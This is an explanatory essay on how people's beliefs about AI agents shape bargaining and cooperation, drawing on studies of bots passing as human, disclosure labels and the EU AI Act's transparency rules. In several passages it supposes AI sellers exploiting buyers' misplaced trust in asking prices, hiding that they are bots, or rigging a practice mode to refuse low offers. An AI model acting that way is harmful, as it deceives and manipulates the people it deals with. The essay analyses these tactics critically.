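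### How a seller could profit from a false belief

Suppose a buyer thinks an item is worth 100 and is right. An AI seller asks 140. The buyer takes this as an expert opinion and gives it half the weight, so they now value the item at

½ × 100 + ½ × 140 = 120.

If the seller chose the asking price freely, the price carries no information about the item's value, and the buyer may overpay by up to 20. More generally, a buyer who values the item at *E* and gives weight *w* to an asking price of *A* may overpay by up to *w*(*A* − *E*).

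If the seller would have accepted 90, the error just moves money from the buyer to the seller, who profits by 30 at a price of 120 instead of 10 at a price of 100. But if the item is worth 110 to the seller and only 100 to the buyer, there should be no sale. At a price of 115, the seller gains 5 and the buyer loses 15, so together they are 10 worse off.

This works only if the seller knows roughly how much weight buyers give to the asking price, because a buyer who gives it none may walk away from a price of 140. But the seller can find out which asking prices earn the most by trying different ones on different customers, without knowing any psychology.

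The buyer must also get no useful feedback. A dealer who pays 120 and can resell for only 100 will soon stop trusting the AI's prices. Someone who buys a used sofa for their own home may never learn what it was worth or what the seller would have accepted.

Finally, the seller keeps the gain only if competitors don't undercut the price. If another seller offers an identical item at 105, the buyer can go there. Competition protects buyers less for second-hand goods and custom contracts, which are hard to compare. Having several sellers could even hurt the buyer if they use similar pricing programs, because three asking prices of around 140 would look like three experts agreeing.

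Lab experiments support parts of this account. Consumers make counteroffers closer to the price when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a person, and designers can influence how much people trust AI. In ASU News' *Friend or foe?*, researcher Pat Pataranutaporn describes an experiment in which people read a short statement about a chatbot's motives before using it. Those who thought it had caring motives tended to find it more trustworthy and better at its job, and the effect was stronger with a more sophisticated model.

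None of this is evidence that a firm has made money from such beliefs. To test this directly, a company could quote customers the same asking prices through an AI and through human staff, then compare what customers paid with what the items were worth. Fraud is a clearer case of people profiting from misplaced trust. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) examines whether AI can build the kind of trust that criminals exploit in romance-baiting scams. These scams in general, not just those that use AI, have led to more than $4 billion in reported losses in the United States.

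People can gain from a false belief without having planned it. In Jiang and colleagues' mixed groups, the human candidates benefited because selectors gave them credit for the bots' generosity. Selectors chose humans and bots about equally often, although the humans kept nearly 8 points more each time.

### Bots that pass as human

An AI's owner may also gain by hiding that it is an AI. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues measured this gain in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019). They had 698 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for at least 50 rounds, half with another person and half with a bot. They told about half of each group the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite.

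The bot used S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives some lapses and punishes long defection. Counting both people who were told the truth about their partner and people who were misled, people cooperated with the bot 46% of the time, compared with 41% with human partners. But believing that their partner was a bot lowered their cooperation by about ten percentage points. The bot therefore got more cooperation than a real person if it passed as human, but less if people knew it was a bot. It caught up with human pairs only late in the game, because cooperation between humans had declined.

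The penalty became clear in the second and third rounds, whatever the partner had done so far, and lasted until the end of the 50 rounds. *When Trust Collides* (2025), a later study of the prisoner's dilemma, also found that people responded to their partner's stated identity. They took longer to decide when the researchers introduced an AI agent as human, and they were more willing to restore trust in it than in one introduced as a language model.

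Players who expected little from S++ when they knew it was a bot may have helped make that expectation come true. S++ starts with the payoff from mutual cooperation as its target and lowers that target when its partner defects, which makes it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. This happened more when people knew that it was a bot.

Whether these players misjudged the bot is less certain, since Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues didn't ask what they expected it to do. People who cooperated more with the bot did earn more (*r* = 0.58), and S++ rewards cooperation, so many players probably earned less than they could have. But they may have felt less obliged to a machine. The researchers told another 190 people, who knew they were facing a bot, that players do better if they treat it like a human. This made no noticeable difference. Either they didn't believe it, or a false belief about what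 would earn them more wasn't the main reason they held back.

### When disclosure pays off

Jiang and colleagues' second study was more favorable to disclosure. All participants now knew that some candidates might be bots, but only half of the groups saw which candidates were bots. Selectors in these groups chose humans 59% of the times they invested in the first two rounds, but only 42% in the last five.

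The labels helped selectors learn. Selectors underestimated the bots by 4.6 points without labels and by about 2 with them. They also earned more with labels, which cut their average shortfall from the best choice open to them in each round from 3.89 to 2.68. Part of that shortfall is bad luck, because even a selector with accurate beliefs about bots and humans can't know what a particular candidate will return. Jiang and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), which covers three experiments with 975 people.

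The two research groups probably reached different conclusions about learning because their bots worked differently. Jiang and colleagues' bots didn't adapt, and selectors saw what each candidate would have returned, chosen or not. A prejudiced selector therefore kept seeing evidence against the prejudice. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a suspicious player saw only how the bot responded to their own suspicious play.

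This also means disclosure won't always make bots more popular. GPT-4o was unusually generous in this game. If a model returned less than people did, labels would help selectors learn to avoid it.

### Honesty against lost cooperation

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ask whether people might reasonably agree to let bots hide that they are bots. They argue that the people who deal with the bots must make this choice, because anything else would violate their autonomy and dignity. A bot can't ask for permission during an interaction without revealing what it is, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. The researchers compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, which reduced discrimination and helped them hire better players.

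The comparison has a weakness, which they partly acknowledge. An audition screen hides something that doesn't affect how well a musician plays, whereas knowing that a seller is an AI can help a buyer predict what it will do. The musicians also had a claim to fair treatment that a bot doesn't have.

The benefits of hiding that a player is a bot also depend on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides gain if people cooperate more because they don't know they are playing a bot. When a buyer and seller split a fixed sum, anything extra a hidden bot gets comes from the person it is deceiving. In Jiang and colleagues' study, selectors lost points because they didn't know who was a bot, even though the bots were kind to them. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) hypothesizes that people who mistake an AI teammate for a human may also waste effort on courtesies that help only with people.

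However, players labelled as AI earned less in Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining game, which suggests that disclosure can cost the people an AI represents. People who didn't know whether ChatGPT was deciding played much as they would with a human. A vague warning that AI might be involved would therefore probably cost less than a clear label, though it would also give the people facing the AI less information.

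### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. They must know this by the time the interaction begins. The rule does not apply when this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person, or to some law enforcement systems.

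The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply these obligations to AI agents that negotiate or conclude contracts. Such an agent should disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. A notice buried in the terms and conditions or a vague word like "assistant" isn't enough. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

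Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Some older systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the content they generate, but that delay never applied to the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI.

The duty doesn't cover simple automatic replies that don't count as AI, human sales staff who use AI behind the scenes, or exchanges between two AI systems that no person is meant to see. It also doesn't require a seller to reveal its AI's instructions or lowest price.

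Disclosure also doesn't help the buyer who takes an asking price of 140 as an expert opinion. That buyer overpays *because* they know the seller is an AI and think it is well informed. A seller hoping to profit from this belief would willingly make the disclosure that Article 50 requires.

### What corrects a wrong belief

Feedback works best when people can see what would have happened if they had chosen differently and can tell which kind of partner they are learning about. Jiang and colleagues' selectors had both kinds of information and improved within ten rounds. People do worse when they see only the results of their own choices, as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' players did over 50 rounds. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* reports that people never fully understood an AI's strengths and weaknesses, and tended to overestimate its performance relative to their own.

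Explanations have had mixed results. Telling people to treat a bot like a human did not work, and most of the persistent overbidders in Ivanov and colleagues' auction kept overbidding even when they knew exactly how the computer would bid. But knowing the other traders' strategy did reduce mispricing in Akiyama and colleagues' asset market.

An explanation can also make people trust an AI more without making them more accurate. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment in which explanations led people to give more weight to a chatbot's advice, though they gave it less weight when the explanation suggested that the advice was poor. This helps people discount poor advice if the explanation is honest, but a seller has no reason to want its AI to mention the weak points when explaining an asking price of 140.

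Showing people how an AI has behaved looks more promising, but the evidence comes from teamwork, not bargaining. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports on people who worked with an AI that the researchers had designed to perform badly about a third of the time. Many treated it like a human, and some thought its failures made no sense because no person would fail that way. Warning people in advance didn't prevent this. Sharply contrasting examples of good and bad behavior, together with consistent explanations in the language of the task, helped correct it. People got both, so the result doesn't show how much the examples alone helped.

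For a buyer, the equivalent would be a record of the prices the AI asked for and accepted. If it usually asks for 140 and settles for 105, the buyer knows that the asking price isn't an estimate of value and that a low offer is worth making. Sellers have little reason to publish this record, but a marketplace could. It would have to come from the current model with its current instructions.

Changing how the AI looks can also change people's beliefs. This is one of the better-supported remedies, since Dreyfuss and Raux's "black box" presentation helped more people find the best policy. It is less useful in a negotiation, where the AI has to talk.

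In theory, practice is the best way to correct a self-confirming mistake, because people can try an offer of 1 without risking money. The evidence is indirect. People who came back for another game against Dürsch and colleagues' algorithms generally did better, but they may also have been the keenest players. People also learn the right lesson from practice only if the AI behaves the same way when the money is real. A seller that supplied the practice version could set it to refuse every low offer, which would convince buyers that they had to pay more.
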